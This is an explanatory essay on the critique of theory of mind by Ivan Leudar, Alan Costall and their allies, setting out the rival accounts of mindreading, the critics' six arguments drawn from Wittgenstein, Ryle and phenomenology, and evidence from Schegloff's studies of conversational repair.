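# The case against theory of mind: Leudar, Costall and the critique of mentalising

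## What theory of mind claims and what its critics deny

Theory of mind is psychologists' name for the supposed ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, wishes and intentions to oneself and others, and to use them to explain and predict what people do. Using this ability is called mentalising or mindreading. Since the 1980s psychologists have treated theory of mind as a foundation of human social life. They have tested for it in children, apes and computer programs, and some have explained autism and schizophrenia as damage to it. Ivan Leudar, Alan Costall and a small group of psychologists, sociologists and philosophers think the ability as described is largely an artefact of how psychologists set up the problem.

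Suppose Anna is leaving the house. She reaches for the hook by the front door, finds it empty, frowns and pats her coat pockets. Her brother Ben, who borrowed the car an hour ago, looks up and says "Kitchen table." She thanks him and fetches the keys.

According to the theory-of-mind account, Ben saw an arm moving towards a hook and hands moving over a coat. From this he worked out that Anna wanted the car keys, that she believed they were on the hook, and that her belief was false because he had moved them without telling her. He could not see her desire or her belief, but he used them to predict that she would go on searching in the wrong places, and so he spoke. Most theorists take this reasoning to be fast and unconscious, so Ben need not have noticed it.

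In the critics' description of the same ten seconds, Ben saw his sister looking for her keys and told her where they were. People look for keys in plain view, in a hallway, with a coat on, and anyone who knows the household can see it happening. Ben's brain no doubt does a great deal in the meantime, but the critics see no reason to describe his response as inferring a hidden cause from bare movements.

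### From a chimpanzee to the clinic

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and counted an individual as having one if he "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because the system of inferences yields predictions about behaviour. A chimpanzee did not have to infer every state that humans infer, or infer them accurately. They took their human examples from ordinary talk (John believes in ghosts, Bill is only pretending). When a chimpanzee named Sarah picked out photographs of the solutions to a filmed actor's problems, they took her to have understood what he was trying to do, though they granted that this experiment could not exclude other explanations. When they defined the term, they gave no argument there for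 the claim that mental states are unobservable, which the critics would later attack.

The idea behind theory of mind is older than the phrase. In 1956 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars imagined ancestors who could talk only about behaviour until a genius named Jones taught them to explain it by inner episodes modelled on speech. By the 1970s many philosophers thought this account could avoid both Descartes's view of each mind as a private realm and behaviourism's attempt to do without inner states.

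Developmental psychologists soon put the chimpanzee question to children. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the false-belief test, which asks a child what someone who is mistaken about a fact will do. Most children begin to pass it at about four. Researchers could adapt the test to almost any population, and a 2001 review covered 178 studies. Costall and Leudar (2004), in *Where is the ‘Theory’ in Theory of Mind?*, offer a less flattering explanation of theory of mind's success. They argue that since the 1960s developmental psychologists had been running experiments to show that young children could, in the right context, do things that Jean Piaget, the dominant theorist of cognitive development, had thought beyond them. By the 1980s this work had neither undermined Piaget nor produced an alternative, and theory of mind gave psychologists another grand theory to test by experiment.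 Meanwhile, researchers began to treat context as a contaminant to remove instead of studying it. How a theory became popular tells us little about whether it is true, but the critics often return to the complaint about context, which does not depend on this history.

Theory of mind began with a question about an ape, but psychiatry came to use it to describe what is wrong with some people. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith proposed that autistic children have an impaired theory of mind, and in 1992 Christopher Frith extended the idea to schizophrenia. Others have applied it to borderline personality disorder. *Mindreading is an asynchronous joint activity* (2025) reports that researchers still view mindreading mainly in terms of early development, forty years after the first false-belief experiment.

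### Three accounts of how it works

Psychologists who agree that Ben attributed a false belief to Anna disagree about how he did it. The name "theory of mind" is unhelpful here because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* observes, it seems to assume that the ability rests on a theory, which is only one of the proposed explanations.

That explanation is theory-theory, which the philosopher Adam Morton named in 1980. Its defenders hold that people understand minds by applying a body of general knowledge that works like a scientific theory. This knowledge links mental states to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. For example, people who saw an object put somewhere, and have not seen or heard that it was moved, believe it is still there. People who want an object and believe it is in a certain place will, other things being equal, look there. Ben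 reaches his prediction by applying principles like these to Anna. The philosopher David Lewis argued that such platitudes, taken together, also give words like "belief" their meaning, much as a physical theory does for "electron".

Alison Gopnik, Andrew Meltzoff and Henry Wellman argue that children build a theory of mind as scientists build theories, by making predictions and revising the theory when the predictions fail. On Wellman's account, a child of about four replaces a theory in which beliefs simply copy the world with one in which beliefs represent the world and can therefore be wrong.

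Leslie, Baron-Cohen and the philosopher Jerry Fodor were struck instead by how early the ability appears and how independent it is of other abilities. They attribute it to an innate module, a specialised mental mechanism that matures as the child grows. In Leslie's version, the mechanism uses information about a person's past and present behaviour to produce a description with four parts: the person, an attitude, the bit of reality the attitude concerns, and the attitude's content. For the scene in the hall, the description would be "Anna believes of the keys that they are on the hook." Leslie thinks the mechanism is in place during the second year of life, so he has to explain why three-year-olds fail the false-belief test. He proposes that the mechanism attributes a true belief by default, and that suppressing this default takes a separate process, which three-year-olds cannot yet carry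 out.

A module can also break while the rest of the mind keeps working, which made the view attractive to people trying to explain autism. Philosophers usually class the view as a kind of theory-theory because the module contains a body of knowledge about minds, even though children don't work that knowledge out themselves. A module doesn't have to be innate, either. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children acquire theirs from their culture, much as they learn to read.

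Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed independently in 1986 and Alvin Goldman later developed, holds that people don't need most of this knowledge because they can understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Ben has a mind much like Anna's, so he can use his own as a model. He pretends that he wants to drive somewhere and last saw the keys on the hook, uses his own decision-making to settle what he would do, without acting on it, and attributes that decision to Anna.

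Premack and Woodruff had already considered something close to this, which they called empathy, and saw how to test it. If Sarah chose what she herself would do in the actor's place, her choice should not depend on who the actor was. They added in a note that the test no longer works if the simulator can imagine being, say, a three-year-old, because that already requires knowing what three-year-olds know. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols later objected that people make systematic mistakes in predicting others, even when the others seem to have minds similar to theirs and they seem to be imagining the right situation. A defective theory would easily produce such mistakes, but it is hard to see how a working simulation could. Many theorists now accept a mixture of theory and simulation and argue about the proportions.

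### The gap

Each of these accounts starts with observed behaviour and ends with a mental state, and they disagree about the process in between. Philosophers who reject the whole picture say that it assumes an epistemic gap between what we can observe of other people and what we need to know about them, which we must bridge. Costall and Leudar find the same assumption in the design of the experiments, which treat making sense of people as an indirect inference from observable behaviour to hidden mental structures. In their view, this assumption unites a very diverse field. Three years later, in *Getting over “the problem of other minds”*, Costall and Leudar (2007) argued that if the gap is as psychologists describe it, neither a theory nor an innate module can bridge it.

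The charge describes Leslie's module almost literally, and it also fits Goldman's theory, in which the simulator ends by assigning mental states to the other person. It fits Gordon's radical version of simulation theory badly, because there the simulator imaginatively becomes the other person, needs no concepts of mental states to do so, and makes no inference from self to other.

Theory-theorists can also reasonably reply that in psychology "theory" has mostly meant a tacit store of information that guides unconscious processing, so Ben's impression that he simply saw Anna looking for her keys is no evidence against his using one. Seeing the hall table also feels direct, yet according to the predictive processing school in cognitive science, all perception consists of unconscious inferences about the hidden causes of sensation. If so, perceiving other people's minds would involve such inferences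 too.

The reply has its own weakness, which the philosopher Marc Slors calls the model-model fallacy. Being able to model what Ben does as reasoning about beliefs does not by itself show that Ben, or any part of Ben, reasons about beliefs. To get beyond this standoff, the critics need an argument that beliefs and intentions are not hidden, and they take it largely from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle.

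### Leudar, Costall and their allies

Leudar, then at the University of Manchester, and Costall, then at the University of Portsmouth, gathered these objections into a special issue of the journal *Theory & Psychology*, published in October 2004. Their edited book, *Against Theory of Mind* (Leudar and Costall, 2009), followed in March 2009. It has twelve chapters by fourteen authors, including the two editors, and some chapters continue or rework papers from the special issue.

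The contributors came from several traditions that seldom appear in the same volume. Wes Sharrock and Jeff Coulter are sociologists who work in ethnomethodology, Harold Garfinkel's study of the everyday methods people use to make their activities intelligible to each other. They also draw on Wittgenstein and Ryle, who denied that words like "believe" and "intend" are labels for private inner events. Costall's background is in ecological psychology, the school of James Gibson, which holds that perceivers encounter an environment that is already meaningful and do not have to construct one from meaningless stimuli. Vasudevi Reddy and Emma Williams study children's development, and Williams has a particular interest in autism. Rosemarie McCabe wrote about consultations between doctors and patients with schizophrenia, and the philosophers Michael Bavidge and Ian Ground wrote about animals.

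The critics are united mostly by what they reject, and they are quick to criticise it. Costall and Leudar titled one of their chapters "The Madness in the Method", and Sharrock's second chapter accuses discursive psychology, a neighbouring school that also disputes cognitive psychology, of "closet Cartesianism".

Three other writers recur in the debate, and two of them, Daniel Hutto and Reddy, contributed to the book. The third, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, reached a similar position from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. He holds that we mostly respond directly to other people's feelings and intentions and seldom theorise about them. Hutto (2009), in the book's closing chapter, *ToM Rules, but it is not OK!*, keeps more of the ordinary picture. He agrees that adults explain actions by beliefs and desires, and holds that they learn to do so through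 stories. Reddy's position is the closest of the three to the editors'. Reddy and Morris (2004), in *Participants don’t need theories*, argue that infants and toddlers come to know minds by engaging with people, so they do not face the observer's problem of inferring what lies behind behaviour.

### Two questions and two claims

Whether a creature or machine understands minds is a different question from whether we are right to credit it with a mind, though the two are easily confused. Most people credit a newborn with feeling pain without supposing that it understands anyone else's pain. A computer program may correctly answer a question about a character's false belief, but that leaves open whether the program believes anything. The two questions are nested in Sarah's case, because to say that she attributed a purpose to the actor, Premack and Woodruff had to attribute that act of attribution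 to her.

The two questions also need different evidence. To find out whether Sarah understands minds, we look at what she does with others. To decide whether we are right to credit something with a mind, we also have to allow for our tendency to attribute minds too readily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all the viewers described the shapes as agents with motives and purposes, although the shapes had none.

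The critics make a strong claim and a much weaker one. The strong claim is that nobody needs a theory of mind. Sharrock and Coulter (2004), in *ToM*, come close to it when they argue that theory of mind becomes superfluous once we drop certain misconceptions about language. The weak claim is that tests of theory of mind do not measure what people use when they deal with each other. A child in a false-belief test watches a story from outside and answers questions about it, while a child at home can ask, tease, interrupt and be corrected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, last revised November 2025), even a neutral reading of the false-belief results gives no direct insight into what children understand in more natural encounters.

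The weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. A flawed test of an ability does not prove that nobody has it, and a psychologist who accepts the weak claim may just design a better test. Experiments and recordings of everyday life can gradually support the weak claim. The strong claim rests much more on philosophical argument, and it seems vulnerable to ordinary counterexamples, such as a poker player sizing up a bet or a detective wondering what a suspect thinks the police know. Hutto replies that people do theorise about minds, but that this is a peripheral practice that depends on a more basic way of understanding people. His reply is reasonable, though in making it he concedes that it is not literally true that nobody theorises about minds.

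It also comes close to a position that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez reached without rejecting theory of mind. He argues that much of social life runs on routines. A restaurant customer needs to know what waiters do and in what order, but doesn't need to consider what they believe. People reason about what someone believes or wants only when a situation is unclear and the routines break down. If Anna had stood in the hall patting her pockets with the car keys already in her hand, Ben might have had to work out what she thought she had lost, though he could also have asked her.

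## The argument that minds are not hidden behind behaviour

It is easy to believe that Ben simply saw what his sister was doing, because he knew her, the hall and where the keys were. A stranger is a better test. Maya has just moved to a new street. One wet evening she sees a man climb the steps of the house opposite, try the front door, find it locked and pat his left coat pocket, then his right. He swears loudly enough for her to hear. She takes him to be looking for his keys.

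Theory-theorists and their critics would disagree about Maya just as they do about Ben. The critics spread their reasons over several papers, but the argument comes down to six steps:

1. Theory of mind rests on the old philosophical problem of other minds, which assumes that we can observe only behaviour and that minds lie hidden behind it.
2. If minds were hidden in that way, no theory could take us from the behaviour to the mind.
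3. Nobody could have learned words like "want" and "believe" as names for hidden states. We learn them from public conduct, which is part of what they mean.
4. Applying a theory is itself something people do well or badly, so having a theory cannot be what makes them competent.
5. Psychologists who reply that the theory is unconscious or innate have taken away most of what makes something a theory.
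6. In ordinary circumstances we can perceive what people intend and feel, so there is no gap for a theory to bridge.

Some of these steps don't depend on the others. For example, someone who finds the history unconvincing can still accept what the critics say about words.

### 1. An inherited problem

Descartes also looks out of a window in the *Meditations* of 1641. He remarks that we say we see men crossing the square, but we see only hats and coats, which might cover automata, and we judge that there are men underneath. Leudar and Costall trace theory of mind back to this picture through Noam Chomsky and Paul Grice, in a paper for the 2004 special issue on the persistence of the "problem of other minds" in psychology.

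Chomsky argued that speakers know the grammar of their language tacitly. They can't state most of its rules, or become aware of them by trying, so linguists have to work them out from the sentences speakers produce and accept. He claimed Descartes as a forerunner and called one of his books *Cartesian Linguistics*. Once psychologists had accepted knowledge of this kind, they could easily credit a four-year-old with a theory of mind that she could neither state nor notice.

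Grice, a philosopher of language, set out in 1957 to explain what it is for someone to mean something. On his analysis, a speaker S means something by an utterance x if and only if S utters x intending

- (a) that x produce a certain response in an audience A,
- (b) that A recognise that S intends (a), and
- (c) that A respond in that way on the basis of this recognition.

The utterance can be a gesture, and when S is stating something, the response is a belief. By this test, the man on the steps means nothing by patting his pockets. But suppose he notices Maya at her window, catches her eye and pats them again, slowly, with a grimace. Now he intends her to believe that he is locked out, intends her to recognise that intention, and intends her to believe it because she recognises it. Maya has to grasp that he intends her to recognise that he intends her to believe something. Many theorists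 have taken this as a description of what goes on in hearers, and so concluded that communication depends on mindreading.

That conclusion does not follow from Grice's analysis. He disclaimed any wish to be "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and his three conditions do not specify how an audience recognises an intention, so Maya might do it just by looking.

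The beginning of the history also needs correcting. De Bruin (2010) points out in *Mind in practice* that Descartes was not much troubled by other minds, because he trusted that a benevolent God would not deceive him. The problem arose among British philosophers who could no longer rely on that guarantee. Thomas Reid identified it in the eighteenth century, and in the nineteenth John Stuart Mill proposed the best-known solution, the argument from analogy. Mill knew from his own case that bodily changes led to feelings and feelings to outward behaviour. In other people he could observe the bodily changes and the behaviour, and he inferred the feelings in between. De Bruin finds the same argument in simulation theory, whereas theory-theorists keep the inference but drop the analogy.

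So the line from Descartes is less direct than Leudar and Costall draw it, and a dubious origin would not make theory of mind false. Their history is more useful for showing how early the assumption that mental states are unobservable entered the field. Premack and Woodruff included it in their explanation of the term, and later psychologists adopted it along with the term.

### 2. Why a theory could not close the gap

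Costall and Leudar call the problem of other minds insoluble as psychologists formulate it, and their reasoning can be reconstructed with an example. Suppose Maya relies on the generalisation that people who pat their pockets at a locked door usually want their keys. To establish it, somebody would have to compare the patting with the wanting in many cases, which is impossible if nobody ever observes the wanting. Maya could draw on her own experience of being locked out, but she would be generalising from one person to everyone, and nobody could check the result even in principle. Philosophers raised both objections against Mill. If the generalisation were innate, it would still be unchecked.

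The obvious reply is that scientists regularly infer things they cannot observe, such as electrons, without first matching them to their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, many philosophers now justify belief in other minds in the same way, as the best explanation of what people do. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued against Wittgenstein's followers in 1965 that the simplicity, plausibility and predictive success of a whole system of explanation can justify us in applying a word, even if we have never correlated the thing it names with its signs. Maya expects that the man will stop patting and open the door if he finds a key, and that he will ring the bell or telephone someone if he doesn't. Expectations like these are regularly correct. Natural selection, likewise, could preserve a module because its predictions were useful, without any ancestor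 checking it.

As a general claim, then, this step fails. If it worked, it would rule out electrons too.

It also conflates two problems. The philosopher Anita Avramides distinguishes the "thick" problem of whether anyone else has a mind at all from the "thin" one of finding out what a particular person is thinking or feeling. Maya has only the thin problem. She might wonder whether the man has lost his keys or his phone, but not whether he is an automaton. The word "insoluble" suits the thick problem, which psychologists do not try to solve. The philosopher Fred Dretske even held that we can know what other people feel but can only presuppose that they have minds.

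The critics have a better argument about what counts as evidence. A physicist can describe a track in a cloud chamber without mentioning electrons, but if Maya says she saw a man looking for his keys, her description already refers to his mind. If she says only that she saw an arm bend and a palm strike wet cloth, the man could also be brushing off rain or checking for his wallet. Coulter (2008), in *Twenty-five Theses against Cognitivism*, makes the point with the example of crooking an index finger, which can be beckoning, warming up for the piano or, with a gun in the hand, killing someone. He accuses cognitive psychologists of switching between two senses of "stimulus": physical energy arriving at a sense organ, and the situation as a person understands it. A psychologist who starts from the situation as understood has assumed part of what the theory is meant to explain.

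For the same reason, Costall and Leudar want a "breadth psychology" of context instead of a depth psychology of hidden causes. The door, the rain and the coat make the patting a search for keys. A theory-theorist can include the context among the theory's inputs, but must then explain how Maya picks out the relevant parts without already understanding what the man is doing. This is a difficulty for theory-theory, but far from proof that no theory could work.

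### 3. Learning the words

Suppose Maya had learned the word "want" by noticing a certain state in herself and attaching the word to it. Wittgenstein asked how someone in that position could ever get the word wrong. The next time she notices a state, she calls it wanting if it seems the same as before, and nothing could show that it only seemed the same. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right", he wrote, and so there can be no talk of "right" at all. Her mother couldn't have taught her the word either, because she couldn't see the state, though she could see Maya reaching for a biscuit and howling when it went back in the tin.

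Sharrock and Coulter write in this tradition when they accuse theory of mind of misconceptions about language. Coulter's later theses apply Wittgenstein's argument even to words that seem purely private, such as "dreamt". A child who has just woken might say that there was a tiger in the room. The adults can't confirm this, but instead of dismissing it they teach the child to begin the report with "I dreamt that".

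Wittgenstein used a disease to explain the difference between a criterion and a piece of evidence, which he called a symptom. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus is the criterion of angina, because it is part of what the word means. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, something that experience has shown to go with the disease. Similarly, trying the handle, going through one's pockets and stopping when the key turns up are criteria for looking for one's keys, since anyone who has learned the phrase has learned that it means this sort of thing. If the porch light stays on whenever someone lingers at the door, Maya may discover over the months that a long light is a symptom of a lost key.

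Chihara and Fodor took this to be behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour or tendencies to behave. Wittgenstein had anticipated the charge and denied it. His defenders say that a criterion is more than a correlate of a mental state but does not entail one. On Crispin Wright's version, someone who sees that the criteria are satisfied, and knows of no evidence to the contrary, is entitled to say that the person is in that state, but later evidence can overturn the claim. The man on the steps might turn out to be an actor rehearsing. A behaviourist who equated looking for keys with certain movements could not allow for that.

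The defence works better for Wittgenstein than for some of his followers in the critics' camp. Coulter challenges his opponents to show that mental concepts cannot be analysed "without residue" into conduct, dispositions, capacities, circumstances and other "outer" matters. He includes more than bare movements and rejects the behaviourism of John Watson and B. F. Skinner, but "without residue" is still a strong claim. Suppose the man stops patting and stands still, going back over his day to work out where he left the keys. He is certainly thinking, but Maya can see only a man standing in the rain. Coulter can reply that the man could tell her about it afterwards, and that we would treat his account as settling the matter. But the man would be reporting something that happened while he stood there.

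Ordinary speakers also talk as if thoughts were inner events, which is awkward for philosophers who appeal to ordinary usage. In *Clarifying the Point*, McHoul and Rapley (2006) call Sharrock and Coulter's critique "devastating" but see this difficulty. If mental words never refer to inner states, then anyone who thinks they do is mistaken, including lay people, and the analyst ends up treating ordinary usage ironically. McHoul and Rapley look instead at what people do with such talk. Harvey Sacks, the founder of conversation analysis, found that saying "I just had a thought" in a conversation marks what follows as on topic.

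The argument about words succeeds against the view that we learn what wanting is by looking inward and then extend the word to others. It therefore threatens the versions of simulation theory that start from introspection, but it does much less damage to theory-theory. Chihara and Fodor agree that children do not learn mental words by introspection. In their view, children learn from public talk how wants, beliefs and behaviour are connected, including how to explain behaviour by thoughts and feelings. People also learn "electron" from public talk, and electrons are still unobservable. Sharrock and Coulter need a further argument that "want" is unlike "electron", and the best available one is that a child can use "want" correctly without any explanatory theory, just by joining in with others.

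### 4. Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a principle and then acting on it. But people can also consult a principle intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required consulting a principle first, that consultation, to be intelligent, would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin.

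If Maya understands people by applying a theory, she faces a regress. She knows that people who want to get into a house and think their keys are in a pocket will, other things being equal, feel in the pocket. She also knows what smokers do when they want a lighter and what people do when they think they have lost a wallet, so she has to choose the right principle and judge that other things are equal this evening. If that takes a further theory about when to apply theories, she will need another theory to apply that one, and so on without end. At some point she must just be good at understanding people, and the critics ask why that skill could not explain her understanding from the start.

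Ryle's regress argument refutes the view that understanding people always means consulting a theory, but two replies limit what it shows. Carl Ginet observed that someone who leaves a room by turning the doorknob uses the knowledge that the knob opens the door without formulating it. People can use what they know without first consulting it, and in that case the regress never starts. Fodor answered on behalf of psychologists that the regress ends in operations so simple that a mechanism can carry them out without understanding anything, as a computer executes its instructions without needing instructions on how to execute them.

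Fodor saves the theory by attributing it to a mechanism in Maya's head rather than to Maya herself, but the critics raise a further question about this version.

### 5. What is left of the word "theory"

A scientific theory is something people write down, argue over and sometimes give up. Maya can't state her supposed theory of mind, and if it sits in an innate module of the kind Fodor and Leslie describe, she can't use the rest of what she knows to revise it. Costall and Leudar therefore asked, in the title of their 2004 paper, where the theory in theory of mind is, and answered that it lies largely in the design of the experiments.

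Coulter sharpens the complaint by distinguishing rules that people follow from rules that their behaviour merely fits. A cyclist going round a corner keeps upright by adjusting the curve of the path in proportion to the imbalance divided by the square of the speed. An engineer could use this formula to build a riding robot, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and in Coulter's view nobody can follow a rule they know nothing about. Maya's understanding of the man may likewise fit a set of principles about belief and desire without her using any of them, and to conclude from the fit that she does use them would be the model-model fallacy again.

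Gopnik and Wellman can answer that their version keeps much of what matters in a theory, since they hold that children revise it when predictions fail. Defenders of a module can give up the word "theory" and speak of stored information, but they still need to show that this information is more than a description of Maya's behaviour from outside. Gareth Evans suggested a way to do this in 1981, when philosophers raised the same doubt about tacit knowledge of grammar. On his account, to credit someone with tacit knowledge of a principle is to say that one underlying state explains all the abilities that depend on it, so people should acquire and lose those abilities together. A cyclist can stay upright whether or not a stored equation passes this test, but a child's theory of mind has to pass it. If a single principle about mistaken beliefs lies behind her answers, she should become able to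 predict, explain and exploit other people's mistakes at about the same time.

Costall and Leudar therefore ask a fair question, whether "theory" still means anything once the theory is unconscious, and psychologists have often been careless about it. But the question may have an answer. That answer depends on how abilities cluster in children and patients, so philosophers can't settle it by analysing the word.

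### 6. Seeing what someone is doing

The five steps so far are mostly negative. The positive claim comes from phenomenology, where Max Scheler wrote in 1913 that we are directly acquainted with another person's joy in his laughter and his shame in his blushing. Gallagher (2008) revived the idea in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, arguing against theory-theory and simulation theory that we directly perceive other people's intentions and feelings. He contrasts "dumb" perception, in which someone looking at a car sees redness and a shape and has to work out that they make up a car, with "smart" perception, in which the person sees the car. On the smart account, Maya likewise sees an annoyed man hunting for his keys, without having to work this out from cloth and a moving hand.

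The man may be a burglar who has noticed a neighbour watching, and who tries the door, pats his pockets and swears to make it look as if he has lost his keys. Wright can say that Maya is still entitled to her belief until she learns more, though he admits that this leaves the sceptic some room to object. John McDowell makes no such concession. He holds that Maya sees either behaviour that expresses the man's state of mind or behaviour that only appears to, and that the second possibility does not turn the first into mere appearance. If the man really has lost his keys, she sees that he has, even though she could be mistaken on another evening.

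Ryle made a simpler point, that there can be false coins only where there are genuine ones. The burglar's act works because someone patting their pockets at a locked door normally is looking for their keys. The fact that anyone might be pretending therefore doesn't mean that everyone might always be pretending. But this doesn't help Maya decide whether the man on the steps is pretending. She will have to watch what he does next, or think, and in thinking she may well consider what he wants her to believe. So the critics can admit that people lie and hide things without giving up direct perception, but they can't also maintain that nobody ever needs to reason about hidden thoughts.

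The most common objection is that the inference may be unconscious. As with Ben, Maya may feel that she simply saw what the man was doing and still have inferred it. Pierre Jacob, Mitchell Herschbach and Peter Carruthers allow for inferences of this kind. Dan Zahavi, who defends direct perception, replies that complicated brain processing and reliance on context do not amount to inference, since seeing a coffee cup involves both and, he says, nobody claims that we infer the cup. Predictive-processing theorists do claim this.

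The philosopher Spaulding, in *On Direct Social Perception*, thinks both sides are stuck because neither has a principled way to say what an inference is. She lists five senses, from the loosest to the strictest: any computation below the level of awareness, processing that follows Bayesian statistics, processing that uses information from beyond the senses, processing with premises and conclusions, and conscious deliberation. Maya's recognition of the man's purpose is probably an inference in the first three senses and certainly not in the last. Inferentialists tend to rely on the loose senses and defenders of direct perception on the strict ones. Albert Newen, Anna Welpinghus and Georg Juckel, for instance, argued that inferring emotions would be too demanding for infants, and that recognising them can be automatic and involves brain areas outside the prefrontal cortex. Spaulding answers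 that each point counts against inference only if inference must be deliberate and purely prefrontal, which her side never claimed. Lo Presti (2020), in *Leave inference alone*, goes further, using a sense of "inference" that draws on Sellars to argue that understanding someone can be both inferential and directly perceptual.

Coulter would refuse the loose senses because he thinks that people infer things and their brains do not, just as people, not their brains, ride bicycles. That may be right about the verb, but psychologists can restate their hypothesis without it, by asking whether some process in Maya represents the man as wanting his keys and believing that they are in his coat. We cannot find that out from how her understanding feels or from the grammar of "infer". Carruthers accepts that we often perceive other people's mental states, and thinks that unconscious mindreading makes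 this possible. If he is right, Gallagher describes Maya's experience correctly, but Maya still has a theory of mind. The weakest point in the argument is the move from "we see it" to "we need no theory".

Spaulding suggests that defenders of direct perception should claim only that some beliefs about other people's minds are basic perceptual beliefs. A belief qualifies only if the system producing it starts from signals at the sense organs, takes in nothing that the person controls voluntarily, uses no conscious beliefs and has developed normally. Maya's beliefs that the man is annoyed and that he is reaching into his pocket could qualify, but her belief that he means to go to bed early could not, because she would have to draw on her other beliefs about him. Spaulding concludes that only short-lived emotions and the intentions that guide immediate movements qualify. Herschbach (2015), in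 *Direct Social Perception and Dual Process Theories of Mindreading*, also notes that defenders usually restrict the thesis to intentions and emotions. This leaves out belief, the state that psychologists of theory of mind have studied most. A module like Leslie's might well meet all four of Spaulding's conditions, so even a basic perceptual belief could be a product of theory of mind.

The critics can claim that we see more of people's intentions than Spaulding allows. Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, argued in 1957 that to act intentionally is to act in a way that invites the question "Why?", where the answer gives a reason. If we ask why a man is patting his coat, the answer might be that he is looking for his keys, and that he wants them so he can get in. On her view these answers are wider descriptions of what he is already doing, so someone who sees him trying to get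 in has seen an intention that goes well beyond the movement of his hand. This argument doesn't cover an intention to vote next month, which he may not have begun to act on. Meyer and Baggs (2025), in *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian*, take up a 2024 proposal by Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Annemarie Kalis to build on Anscombe's account of intention. Coulter argues that people's beliefs, too, are shown in what they say and do. The man's hand in his left pocket does show that he thinks the keys might be there, but not whether he also believes that his wife is at home and ignoring the bell.

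Meyer and Baggs support direct perception, but they think the debate remains too conceptual, with no agreed research programme, and that its contributors have spent too much effort on what is wrong with theory of mind. They want experiments that identify what in the visible scene people respond to, and they point to a 2010 study by Jay Pratt and colleagues. Participants watched four shapes drift around a screen and bounce off each other. One shape then changed direction without hitting anything, as living things do, and shortly afterwards one of the four changed in a way that participants had to report. They responded faster when the shape that changed was the one that had moved by itself. This is good evidence that self-propelled movement attracts attention automatically, but it does not show that people can see that somebody wants his keys.

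They also separate two claims that are often confused in the debate: that an onlooker can see what people are doing, and that we normally understand people by dealing with them. Gallagher's car example illustrates only the onlooker's position, though in a 2020 book he rejects the assumption that we know others mainly by observing them. The claim about dealing with people would still hold even if direct perception turned out to be fast mindreading. Maya can open her window and ask the man whether he is locked out. If he lives there, he will probably say so, while a burglar will have to make up an answer.

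## How speakers show each other what they understand

If Maya calls "Are you locked out?" and the man answers "Sorry, I'll keep it down", she learns that he took her question as a complaint about the swearing. She can correct him, and he can answer again. Conversation analysts have recorded many exchanges like this, and the recordings are some of the critics' best evidence.

Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed conversation analysis in the 1960s and 1970s. They recorded talk that would have happened anyway, transcribed it in detail, including pauses, overlaps and false starts, and worked out turn by turn what each speaker was doing. To work out what a remark meant, an analyst can look at how the next speaker responded.

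*Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff 1992) shows that even a one-word answer can reveal a good deal about what a speaker has understood. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows that she thinks the other person has finished, that she heard a question, that yes or no would not answer it, and that she didn't take it as an invitation to tell a long story. If he then says "That's good", he shows that he took her answer as complete and favourable. Both show this by answering, without trying to.

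Garfinkel argued that people understand each other by using shared procedures for making sense of each other. Sociologists had usually explained shared understanding by a common culture, which supposedly put much the same contents into everyone's mind. Schegloff adds that speakers are normally present and can object to how others interpret their remarks.

### Shelters and roads

In one of Schegloff's recordings, made at a civil defence headquarters, Annie, the press relations officer, needs information for the media from Zebrach, the chief engineer. She asks him which ones are closed and which ones are open. She doesn't say what the "ones" are, and Zebrach doesn't ask. He answers "Most of 'em" and starts pointing, saying "this, this, this, this."

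Zebrach's answer shows Annie that he heard a question, that he thinks he can answer it, and that he took "ones" to mean shelters. While he is still pointing, she says "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." He says "Oh!" and, after eight seconds, checks that she wants to know about the closed ones. She confirms it, and he begins a new list with Broadway.

Schegloff calls Annie's correction a third position repair because it comes third, after her question and an answer that shows Zebrach misunderstood it. These repairs have up to four parts. The speaker says something like "no", accepts any apology or excuse from the other person, rejects the misunderstanding ("I don't mean..."), and then says what they meant more clearly, usually starting with "I mean". Annie uses only the last two parts. Speakers almost always keep to this order, and some who say "I mean" too early break off,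 add the part they skipped, and start again. The repair also gives Zebrach another chance to answer, which he takes.

People catch most misunderstandings sooner than this. In another recording, Marcia tells her ex-husband that the top was "ripped off" their son's car, and adds at once that somebody helped themselves, in case he thinks it was torn. He still checks by saying "Stolen." Occasionally a misunderstanding lasts one turn longer than Annie's. Marty, a visiting researcher, asks the receptionist Loes whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. He asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, and she says "Oh, you want one." She realises from his second question, without being told, that she misunderstood the first. According to Schegloff, conversation has no systematic way to catch a misunderstanding that gets past this point.

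For the critics, Annie's case is close to ideal, because Zebrach is pointing at what he has in mind and she doesn't have to work it out in private. But Schegloff also says that a speaker can make this kind of repair only if she grasps that the answer rests on a misunderstanding, and what the misunderstanding is. A theory-theorist will say that Annie has therefore attributed to Zebrach the mistaken belief that she meant the shelters. That seems a fair description of what she realised. Still, the recording shows that she would need little theory to realise it, because the mistake is in full view and Zebrach is there to confirm it.

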